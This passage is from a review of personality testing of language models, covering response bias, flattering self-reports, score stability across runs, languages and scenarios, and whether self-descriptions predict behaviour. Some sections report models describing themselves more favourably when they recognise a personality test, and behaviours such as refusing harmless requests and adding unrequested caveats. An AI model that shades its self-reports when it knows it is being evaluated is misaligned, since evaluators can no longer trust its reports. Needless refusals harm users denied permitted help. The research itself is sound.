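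This problem did not show up in alpha, which averaged .94 for Llama 2 when each persona answered all the items in one conversation. The researchers also measured how well a single underlying trait explained the answers to each scale, using an index on which .95 or more is acceptable. Llama 2 averaged only .49, while GPT-4 averaged .78, about the same as the human sample's .79. The difference between GPT-4 and people appeared when the researchers used a more realistic statistical model, which splits each trait into three narrower ones and allows for a tendency to agree. The model fit the human answers well or nearly so, but for the language models the calculation never reached a solution.

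Those three models date from 2023. In a more recent and much broader study, Zierahn and colleagues assessed five Big Five questionnaires and gave their 244 models the one whose content best suited language models. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or higher. These traits therefore share about 85% or more of their variance, so the questionnaire lacks discriminant validity for models.

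That single dimension could be a general tendency towards favourable self-description, which would fit the shift towards socially desirable traits that Zierahn and colleagues found after instruction training. If the items were mostly forward-keyed, response bias could also merge traits by raising a model's scores on all of them together. In either case, a manager can learn little about agreeableness in particular from the scores. Only 3% of their variation lay between models. The bias share is a separate figure that measures how differences between models divide into trait and bias.

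### Flattering answers

Social desirability bias is a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. It differs from favouring one end of the scale, because the flattering answer is "strongly agree" for some items and "strongly disagree" for others.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that models gave more flattering answers when they saw more questions at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of different sizes and started a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 saw one question at a time, it scored 3.64 on agreeableness and 2.87 on neuroticism. With 20 questions at a time, it scored 4.41 and 2.02. Scores on all five traits became more flattering, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Newer models shifted more. Between batches of one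 and ten, Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98.

The researchers attribute this effect to larger batches making it more obvious that the questions come from a personality test. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. But a larger batch also lets a model match its later answers to its earlier ones, so the effect of batch size alone doesn't show that recognizing the test is the cause. In a more convincing second experiment, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test made its answers more flattering even when it saw only one question. The effect was about as large as that of showing it five questions at once.

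Salecha and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was merely agreeing more as the batches grew. They reverse-keyed every item, so that more agreement would lower the scores on desirable traits such as agreeableness. The scores still shifted in the flattering direction, by 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when every item was forward-keyed. Agreement may have contributed to the shift, but it cannot explain all of it.

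The equations for trait and bias cannot detect flattery. A model that gives flattering answers agrees that it tries to help people and disagrees that it can be cold, but so does a model that is kind. Flattery raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean. This increases the difference between them, which the equations use to estimate the trait, but leaves their sum, which is used to estimate bias, unchanged. The support agent's means of 4.6 and 1.4 give a trait estimate of 4.6 and a bias of zero, yet raters who read its conversations gave it only 3.1.

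In the comparison of 56 models, the 10–19% of the differences that counted as trait may include differences in how favorably the models describe themselves, so the share that reflects how they behave could be smaller. A favorable bias shared equally by all the models would not affect these percentages, because it would raise every model's score by the same amount.

Later models still give flattering answers when a prompt invites them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. Each persona answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction produced a significant flattering shift in all five traits for all nine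 models.

The researchers then paired the same 60 statements. The statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally flattering. For example, a pair might contain "I keep my promises" and "I comfort people who are upset". The model had to say which one fitted it better, so it could not fully claim both virtues. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

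The paired-statement format recovered the personas' assigned traits somewhat less well than separate ratings did, although most of the correlations were still .50 or higher. This may be partly because it used 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings. The experiment measures how far models can distort a profile when told to, but it doesn't show how much they skew their answers favorably without being told. Still, evaluators have good reason to prefer paired statements when their prompt suggests that a model's answers will have consequences.

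### How researchers have responded

*MindShift* (2025) defends using the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire for people, with large models trained to follow instructions. When prompts pushed Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models towards or away from a characteristic, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI also has built-in checks for inconsistent answers, which are useful for throwing out careless ones. Models that passed a standard human cut-off on one of these checks had a high alpha, and the results of those that failed were untrustworthy. But the prompts assigned the traits, so the prompting result is weak evidence about whether models differ without a prompt, and a high alpha can come from response bias.

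Balanced keying is the simplest remedy. It stops response bias from raising or lowering a model's score, and it shows when high reliability was due to bias. It cannot make items measure a trait they fail to measure, which is why the models' consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales. Good reverse-keyed items are also laborious to write, so Meyer and colleagues propose keeping the wording of all the items and reversing the answer scale for half of them, so that 1 means "strongly agree". Nobody has tested this yet, though reversing the answer scale for every item did not help.

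Another response is to write items for models from the start. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to find the dimensions on which models vary and build tests for those. Contreras did this with items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. About half the items were reverse-keyed, and the five resulting scales had alphas of at least .93.

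These alphas could still reflect response bias. Contreras decided which items to reverse based on how each varied with the others in the models' answers. If bias makes a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item rise together, this method scores them in the same direction, and the bias raises alpha. Scoring each item by its intended keying would be a stricter test.

Researchers disagree about what the failures imply. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' test responses against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the responses fully met none of them. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions at all. Their results would look the same if models had stable tendencies that human questionnaires miss, and many of the items apply only to someone with a body or a social life. A model's behaviour also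 depends heavily on context, so models may have few stable tendencies beyond those produced by training, such as helpfulness.

The best evidence that models do differ comes from a study that dropped questionnaires and estimated bias directly. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete each word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. They split each rating into parts:

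rating = overall average + consensus on the word + the model's bias + the model's own view of the word + noise

If most models rate "inheritance" 6 out of 9 for pleasantness, a model that rates words one point higher than the others on average should give it a 7. If it gives a 4 every time, the three-point difference is specific to how that model rates that word. Separating such differences from noise requires repeated ratings, so each model rated every word five times.

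Models' unusual ratings of particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with one gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 than from those of other models, a pattern that neither response bias nor random noise can explain.

Such a pattern is more like a man's tendency to bully his subordinates and be friendly to his superiors than like his average level of aggression, so it isn't yet a trait score. Knowing that a model rates "inheritance" as unpleasant doesn't help a manager predict how the model will treat a customer. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything the models do.

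## How stable trait scores are across runs, wordings, languages and situations

The support agent's score of 4.6 was measured with questions in English, each asked in a fresh conversation with no customer involved. In use, the same model may answer in Chinese, after 40 messages about a lost parcel, or after its developer has updated it. A model's context is everything in its input besides the question, and a score that changes with the context describes the model only under the test conditions. Researchers call a score stable if it stays about the same across such changes, but they use the word for several different results.

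### Four kinds of stability

A score is *repeatable* if a model gets about the same number when it retakes a test under the same conditions. Three other kinds of stability describe what stays the same when the conditions change. *Average-level stability* means that the mean score of a group of models stays the same. *Rank-order stability* means that the models keep their order on a trait, and researchers measure it by correlating the models' scores in one condition with their scores in the other. *Within-model stability*, which psychologists call ipsative stability, means that a single model keeps the same profile of high and low traits. Researchers measure it by correlating that model's scores on all the traits in one condition with its scores on the same traits in the other.

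These invented scores show how one kind can hold while another fails:

| Model | Agreeableness in English | Agreeableness in Chinese | Conscientiousness in English | Conscientiousness in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The averages are the same in both languages, and every model remains more agreeable than conscientious. But the order on agreeableness reverses, so a manager who chose the most agreeable model in English would get the least agreeable of the three when serving customers in Chinese. If instead every model lost one point of agreeableness in Chinese and nothing else changed, the order would stay the same, but the average would drop to 3.4 and each model would become more conscientious than agreeable. Either change could occur whether or not scores are repeatable,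 since the 4.6 could be the average of 30 identical runs or of 30 runs between 3.8 and 5.

Within-model stability is easy to overestimate because most models describe themselves as agreeable, conscientious and not at all neurotic. One model's profile in English will therefore correlate highly with its own profile in Chinese, but also with most other models' profiles in Chinese. A stricter test would subtract the average profile of all the models from each profile before correlating them.

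### Repeated runs, question order and rewording

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers from 29 models, most of them open, for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). The models answered the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on three antisocial traits, one question at a time in a continuing conversation. The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 random orders. Except when testing the effect of reasoning, they set the temperature to 0, so the differences between runs came from the question order, not random sampling.

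For each question, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers over the 250 runs. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, a model that answers 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. They point out that some of the difference between larger and smaller models may not reflect greater stability, because the larger models' answers lie closer to the ends of the scale and have less room to vary.

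Shuffling the questions affected the answers only when the models could see the earlier questions and their own replies. Keeping this history made answers much more variable among 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but more consistent among four larger models. The larger models may simply have matched their later answers to their earlier ones.

The researchers also used a Qwen3 model to write 100 paraphrases of each question, and two of the researchers checked the wording. Paraphrasing added to the variation caused by shuffling in the four larger models but made no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones. Four models are too few to show that size is the reason. Questionnaires adapted to replace items that suit only people produced about as much variation as the originals. In the adapted versions, for example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects".

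Reasoning before answering made the answers less repeatable in most of the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The temperature was 0.6 in this comparison, so chance affected the answers both with and without reasoning. In several model families, reasoning also made the model more certain of the answer it gave. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run and then answers accordingly. Given the item "I start arguments", a model might reason in one run that it often corrects users' mistakes and answer 3, then reason in another that it is always polite and answer 1, and be fairly certain both times.

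Average scores are more stable than single answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning altered the spread of OpenAI models' BFI scores but left the averages largely unchanged.

Huang and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a much more favourable conclusion than Tosato and colleagues. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, they gave each model the BFI in 2,500 settings, which varied the instructions, the wording of the items, the language, and the labels and order of the answer options. They judged the models' trait scores to be satisfactorily consistent.

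Both studies can be right, because one emphasised single questions and the other whole scales. If a scale has *k* items, each with the same standard deviation from run to run, and the shifts in any two items correlate at *r*, then

standard deviation of the trait score = standard deviation of an item × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

The BFI has nine agreeableness items. If each item has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the shifts are unrelated (*r* = 0), the agreeableness score has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the shifts are partly shared, for example because an early answer influences several later ones, less of the variation cancels. With *r* = .3, the score's standard deviation is 0.18.

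With variation of 0.18, a score of 4.3 is enough to show that a model describes itself as more agreeable than the average person, who scores 3.7, but a single run each is not enough to rank two models that score 4.3 and 4.2. Response bias can also make scores look consistent, as it does with Cronbach's alpha.

Tosato and colleagues' data don't fully support their suggestion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. They measured only answers to questionnaires, and these varied modestly in the largest models. Their results do show that it was a mistake, in some early studies, to give a model one questionnaire in one order and treat the result as exact.

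### Language

Averaging over runs does not remove the effect of anything constant across them, such as the language. The Hungarian news report *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (PCWPlus, October 2026) describes a study in *Royal Society Open Science* by researchers at China's University of Science and Technology. They gave the BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese, and also to Le Chat in French, 30 times in each language.

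Two of the systems traded places on openness:

| System | Openness in English | Openness in Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

Their joint average falls only from 4.56 to 4.42, but their order reverses. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. *Effects of personality steering* reports a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs for GPT-4o's openness, and with that much variation, an average of 30 runs would be off by only about 0.05. ChatGPT-4o's drop is also about as large as the standard deviation among people.

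A faulty translation cannot easily explain the reversal either. If the Chinese items were harder to agree with, both systems should have scored lower. A general tendency to agree more in one language would mostly cancel out, because half of the BFI-2's items are reverse-keyed. The two systems must respond differently to the change of language, perhaps because their developers trained them on different mixtures of English and Chinese text. Still, an item could have a different meaning for each system, so the scores do not prove that ChatGPT-4o is less open with Chinese users.

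Tests with other languages and questionnaires found smaller differences. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared scores in seven languages with scores in English and found deviations of between 5% and about 20% on 43 of 112 subscales, and less than 5% on the rest. Extraversion on a version of the Eysenck questionnaire was 8.2% higher in Russian. The largest deviation, 20.2%, was in Arabic, on a scale that measures how far people base their self-worth on God's love. That deviation may reflect what Arabic texts typically say about religion more than a disposition of the model.

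The language an agent uses can also affect its behavior outside questionnaires. Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, reports research in which Claude showed greater warmth and used more polite phrasing in Arabic. But in the dialogues behind *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, switching between English and Japanese did not change the rated traits uniformly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash rating both languages, large differences appeared in only a few combinations of personality, role and style, such as an agent with no assigned personality chatting in an emotional style and a neurotic salesperson speaking rationally. In the other combinations, detailed instructions about character and role may have reduced the effect of language. A developer who writes such instructions might therefore see smaller differences between languages than a questionnaire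 given to the model without them would suggest.

### Described places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether an imagined situation changes a model's scores. They gave four models and two agent systems the NEO-FFI, a Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait and trait scores from 12 to 60. Each took it once without a situation and again after a prompt that put it in a place, such as a bar or a workplace, and in the middle of a life event, such as marriage or unemployment.

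Some of the shifts were large. When the event was a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6, while its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Each trait has 12 items, so these are average changes of about 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0 per item on the five-point answer scale. A fall of 0.5 would close most of the 0.6-point gap in agreeableness between GPT-4o and the average person.

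To compare situations, Yu and colleagues calculated change coefficients. The basic version comes from the equation

score = baseline + *B* × situation + noise

where the situation is 1 if the prompt describes it and 0 if it doesn't, so *B* is the average change that the situation brings about. For life events, they divided the change by a standard deviation:

standardised change = (mean after − mean before) / standard deviation

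The average absolute coefficient for divorce across the five traits was 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 6.27 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.05 for people in earlier psychological research. Yu and colleagues conclude that models often overreact to events by a factor of ten or more.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the standard deviations appear to measure different things. Among people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ, while for a single model it can reflect only the small differences between its own runs. Gemini's extraversion score reportedly fell by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce. A fall that large would not fit on a scale from 12 to 60 if the standard deviation were close to the spread among people.

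The coefficients for the other two models are unusable. Claude Sonnet 4's figures for life events are the human figures multiplied by a constant for each trait, such as 1.4 for conscientiousness, and GPT-OSS-120b's extraversion figures are the human ones multiplied by 1.9. For places, both models' figures are multiples of Gemini's. Separate measurements would not be constant multiples of each other. The text and tables also contradict each other. According to the text, Gemini became more extraverted in several places, by up to 10 points, but its extraversion coefficients in the tables are negative for all six places.

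Even GPT-4o-mini's results can be explained more simply by instruction-following than by an unstable personality. The prompt told the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and added that the place and event might influence its thoughts. It also showed the model its previous scores and some of its previous answers before the retest. A model that follows instructions well would treat this as a request to play someone going through a divorce. A control using the same prompt with an uneventful situation, such as an ordinary day, would help show how much of the change comes from the prompt's wording rather than the event.

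The contrast between models and agent systems is more relevant to the manager, who will deploy an agent rather than a bare model. The study's two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, are frameworks that surround a model with instructions and other components, and both ran on GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt described a place, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points. CAMEL's fell by about 4 to 6, and AutoGen's fell by nearly 20 for several places, or about 1.7 points on the answer scale. Since the underlying model was the same, the difference must come largely from the components around it. These figures are approximate because the tables of coefficients leave out both agent systems, and the disagreements elsewhere in the paper are another reason for caution.

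AutoGen gave nearly the same answers each time it was tested in a given situation, but very different answers when the situation changed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated tests, a single AutoGen test had a reliability of .93 without a situation and .91 with one, compared with .67 and .64 for GPT-4o-mini. All these reliabilities may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers automatically reran tests whose results varied too much.

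Finally, Yu and colleagues assigned GPT-4o-mini high, medium or low levels of each trait and repeated the experiment. After a divorce, the neuroticism score of the low-neuroticism persona rose by 6.2 points, while that of the high-neuroticism persona fell by 2.7. They interpret this as the assigned trait controlling how the model reacts to stress. But the limits of the scale, which runs from 12 to 60, may partly explain the pattern, because the low persona started at 13.5 and the high persona at 55.1. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini without an assigned personality is more informative. Its score rose by 11.6 points, more than either persona's score changed, so an explicit persona may steady the score, at least in the short run.

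### Conversation topics, roles and long conversations

Every conversation has a topic, and *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an unrelated topic changes what a model says about itself. The study measured values (what a person finds important, such as benevolence, tradition and power) rather than traits (how a person tends to behave), so its numbers may not carry over exactly to the Big Five.

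The study covered 21 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. A second copy of each model played a user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the researchers asked the model the questions from a 40-item values questionnaire, each one separately after the same conversation. The model had no assigned role in one version of the experiment, and in others it played 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people.

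When they had no role to play, the best models kept fairly stable profiles of values. The average correlation between a model's profiles after two different topics was .84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and .73 for Qwen-72B, but only .47 for the largest Llama 2 chat model. When the models played roles, the researchers could also measure rank-order stability, such as whether a character who valued benevolence more than another after talking about chess still did so after a joke. Rank-order stability was much lower, and Mixtral had the highest correlations, at .43 for Tolkien's characters and .50 for real people.

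For comparison, Kovač and colleagues took two studies that had followed people for years:

| Respondents | What changed | Rank-order stability | Within-individual stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children from age 10 to 12 | Two years of development | .57 | .66 |
| Adults from age 20 to 28 | Eight years of life | .66 | .59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Topic of a short conversation | .43 to .50 with roles | .84 without a role |

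The comparison favours the models, because growing up is a far greater change than switching from chess to poetry, and a fictional character such as Gandalf should score more consistently than a ten-year-old. The low rank-order figures are therefore strong evidence that the simulated characters were less stable than people. But the high within-model figure doesn't show that Mixtral was as stable as a person, because it wasn't tested against changes as large as those the people went through.

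The characters' behavior was also unstable in two of three tasks. In one, a character could give each of 100 beggars up to ten coins, and the researchers checked whether the more generous characters remained so when the preceding topic changed. No model's stability exceeded .31. In another, characters decided whether to return a lost bag to its owner, and the highest stability was .16. In the third, characters based on real people set aside time for religious practice, and the amount was reasonably stable, at up to .68, perhaps because many public figures' religion is well known.

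Longer conversations made the characters' value profiles more alike. As a conversation grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from .42 to .15, with most of the loss in the first 35 messages. Its within-model stability stayed about the same, meaning that each character's values kept much the same order from topic to topic. Rank-order stability fell because, once Gandalf and an orc have nearly the same level of benevolence, small random differences determine which of them ranks higher, and this changes with the topic.

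Kovač and colleagues suspect that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it drift back towards that role. If so, an unusual personality assigned by a developer may fade over a long conversation, while one close to the model's default may show no noticeable change. A questionnaire given only at the start would not detect the fading. The researchers had the resources to run this experiment only with Mixtral, a model from 2023, and current models may hold a role for longer. A developer could easily adapt the experiment by giving several personas the same questions after 5, 20 and 40 messages and checking whether their scores converge.

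### Later dates and new versions

Scores can also change between test dates. *Personality testing of large language models*, a 2024 study, repeated personality tests on several models and found limited stability over time. An evaluator who gets a different result later may not know whether it arose by chance or because the developer changed the model.

A new model version does not affect all traits equally. In the BFI scores from *Effects of personality steering*, extraversion fell by about 0.7 human standard deviations from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, while conscientiousness barely changed. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, conscientiousness rose by about 0.8 and agreeableness stayed the same, so an evaluator could not have predicted from the first update which trait would change in the second.

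Stability can also change between releases of the same model. Kovač and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-3.5 a few months apart and found the newer one slightly less stable throughout. When the models played Tolkien's characters, rank-order stability was .15 for the newer release and .20 for the older one. They suggest that further training to make the model behave acceptably may have made it worse at playing villains and more likely to adjust to whoever it was talking to.

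## Whether a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour

The support agent's customers never see its questionnaire. They see its messages and decisions, so its agreeableness score of 4.6 can forecast their trust only by forecasting something the agent does. If behaviour is the only link between the score and trust, the correlations multiply:

*r*(score, trust) = *r*(score, behaviour) × *r*(behaviour, trust)

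Suppose the score correlates at .20 with agreeable behaviour, and agreeable behaviour correlates at .40 with trust. If the score is related to trust only through that behaviour, the two correlate at only .08. Scores and trust could also be correlated for some other reason, for instance if a famous company's models score high and customers trust the company. In that case, the manager could predict trust just as well from the company's name.

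### Personality scores and psychological tasks

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models, from small Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation (controlling impulses and keeping to goals). The models also did text versions of four psychological tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
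- **Stereotyping:** match names from different social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words.
- **Honesty:** answer factual questions and state a level of confidence, then state it again on review.
- **Conformity:** answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user has expressed the opposite opinion.

Research on people suggests the direction of many associations between traits and behaviour. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with good self-regulation take fewer risks. The researchers counted how often the models' associations ran in the same direction as those in people, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The share ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait's result was clearly different from 50%.

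The largest models did somewhat better, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above chance, and one such result among 12 models could be luck. About 24% of associations were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance, so some may be real. But only 52% of the significant ones were in the same direction as in humans.

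These percentages are less useful for choosing between models than they seem, because the researchers calculated the associations separately within each model, using the variation in its answers across prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) later pointed out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the questionnaires and tasks also took place in separate conversations that shared only their settings. The test therefore measures whether GPT-4o conforms more under the settings in which it describes itself as more agreeable, not whether the more agreeable of two models conforms more. An instruction-trained model's self-description changes little between settings, so there is little variation from which to predict its behaviour.

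The persona-prompt experiment is more informative because it changed the models' self-descriptions a great deal. Prompting the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-reported agreeableness. Their conformity changed little and inconsistently, although at least one of the three ways of writing the persona had a significant effect on it. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

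Serapio-García and colleagues found that assigned traits do carry over to the social media posts a model writes. The two results are compatible if a persona changes an agent's tone more easily than its decisions. A support agent with a warm persona may write warmer messages and still refuse as many refunds.

### Questionnaire statements turned into requests for advice

A fair test of self-description should compare a model's description of a behaviour with that same behaviour. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues built such a test, STAR, at Google (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). It covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

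The researchers started with 260 statements from human questionnaires and rewrote 155 of them as statements about giving advice. For example, they turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" into a recommendation that upset people try to put themselves in the other person's shoes. They dropped the rest, such as one about sweating when anxious, because they could not be turned into advice. Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement. In each scenario, a user describes a dilemma with two options, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it.

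In one scenario, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking at once, while all ten people who judged the scenario preferred to wait.

Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers paired statements with the wrong scenarios in a sample of 100. The checkers rejected 87% of these mismatched pairs, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones.

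Each of 25 models answered every scenario 20 times in its own words, and another model identified which option each answer recommended. The researchers compared these recommendations with the models' agreement with the rewritten statements. They used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a one-sided dilemma is a "strong situation", meaning that the circumstances determine the answer.

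All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This gap is hard to interpret because the share of impulsive recommendations depends on how tempting the scenarios make that option. Comparing the models' rankings avoids this problem, since every model faced the same scenarios. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait still did not reliably give advice that showed more of it.

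Self-reports were no better at predicting which kinds of advice a particular model would give. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked whether a model that agreed more strongly with one statement than another also gave advice that matched that statement more. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement tended to go with less matching advice.

STAR's main limitation is that it required models to make a clear choice in no more than two sentences. Without that instruction, most models hedged. A support agent that is allowed to hedge could show any disposition less strongly than these results suggest, which would make its self-report even less useful for predicting its behaviour.

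### A questionnaire written for models

Both of these studies began with human questionnaires, so their results could mean that human traits are the wrong ones to ask a model about. Contreras avoided this problem by writing 300 items about models' own behaviour. Of the 240 direct statements among them, 100 formed five scales:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
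- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** being original and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding background, caveats and offers that the user did not ask for.

The scales were highly repeatable. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher with scores from the other 15, and the same five groups of items appeared in both sets of runs.

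To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests five times each and collected 2,500 replies. One user asks how many litter boxes two cats need, and another wants a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on statements such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." They gave 906 ratings, or about 37 per model. Each of three AI judges rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models.

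The table shows how the three sources correlated across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges mostly agreed about which models were more cautious, original or wordy, so the models behaved differently. The models' descriptions of themselves did not reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

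Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation of .40 could still be chance, but when each request was analysed separately, self-reported verbosity correlated positively with people's ratings on 13 of the 20 requests, with an average of .22 (*p* = .008). This supporting evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests, because the same 25 models answered every request. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (*r* = .12), but was a better predictor of how often it offered further help (*r* = .35).

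For guardedness, the correlation with people's ratings becomes +.35 if only the four requests meant to test caution are counted. This result is based on fewer than ten ratings per model and is not statistically significant.

Contreras's method of choosing which items to reverse complicates all these results because it can let response bias into the scores. It left all the items within each scale scored in the same direction, so a model that answered "strongly disagree" to everything would get the maximum score for responsiveness. The model would earn points both for denying that it follows instructions exactly as stated and for denying that it treats them as a starting point.

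The verbosity scale is also scored in one direction, but nearly all of its statements describe adding something to an answer, which may be why it predicted behaviour better than the other scales. The weak correlations for those scales show that their scores do not predict behaviour, but are less conclusive about whether models could describe themselves accurately if the scoring removed response bias.

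### Correcting for unreliable measurements

Noisy ratings could also hide a real relationship. If two people read the same reply and disagree about how wordy it is, even a perfect self-report cannot match both of them. Classical test theory gives the size of the loss:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

The criterion is whatever the score should predict, which here is a model's average rating from people. Contreras estimated its reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and comparing them. For verbosity it was only .31, while the self-report had a reliability of .994. The highest correlation anyone could expect to observe was therefore

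√(.994 × .31) = .56

and the corrected correlation is .40 / .56, or about .71. On this estimate, models' descriptions of their own verbosity are fairly accurate, and the ratings are too noisy to show it fully.

The correction raises the correlation but also widens its confidence interval. The 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation of .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives −.32 to 1.25, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. The corrected correlation of .71 is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a very strong one.

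The guardedness ratings had the highest reliability of the five (.62), so noise is a poor explanation for the lack of a positive correlation. The corrected correlations are −.18 for guardedness, .26 for responsiveness, .14 for boldness and −.18 for deference.

The correction cannot remove response bias, because a stable bias counts as part of the true score.

### When AI judges agree with the self-report

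For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. Because people's ratings are slow and expensive to collect, a developer might check the questionnaire against AI judges alone and wrongly conclude that it worked well.

The difference between the two correlations is statistically significant (*p* = .04), but would not be after a correction for testing five scales. Contreras also tried a stricter test. If one underlying tendency explained all three sources, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations (.53 × .59 ≈ .31). The observed correlation of .18 is lower, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

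The AI judges' agreement with the self-reports rose to .67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the judges were not simply rewarding long or heavily formatted replies. They may instead agree because models learn a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. A modest sample of human ratings could expose this problem, but adding more AI judges would not if they had all learned the same idea.

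### What a sample of 25 models can show

If each model counts once and the true correlation is zero, about 95% of studies with *n* models will find a value within roughly ±2/√*n*:

| Number of models | Range of estimates when the true correlation is zero |
|---|---|
| 12 | −.58 to .58 |
| 25 | −.40 to .40 |
| 50 | −.28 to .28 |
| 80 | −.22 to .22 |
| 200 | −.14 to .14 |

The correlation of .40 for verbosity is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce with 25 models. Contreras calculates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size, and about 190 to have the same chance of detecting one of .20.

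Even these numbers are optimistic because they are valid only if the models are independent. Contreras's sample includes three Claude models and four from OpenAI, and models from one developer share training data and methods. If every model in a family describes itself as bold but acts cautiously, the whole family may provide little more evidence than a single model would.

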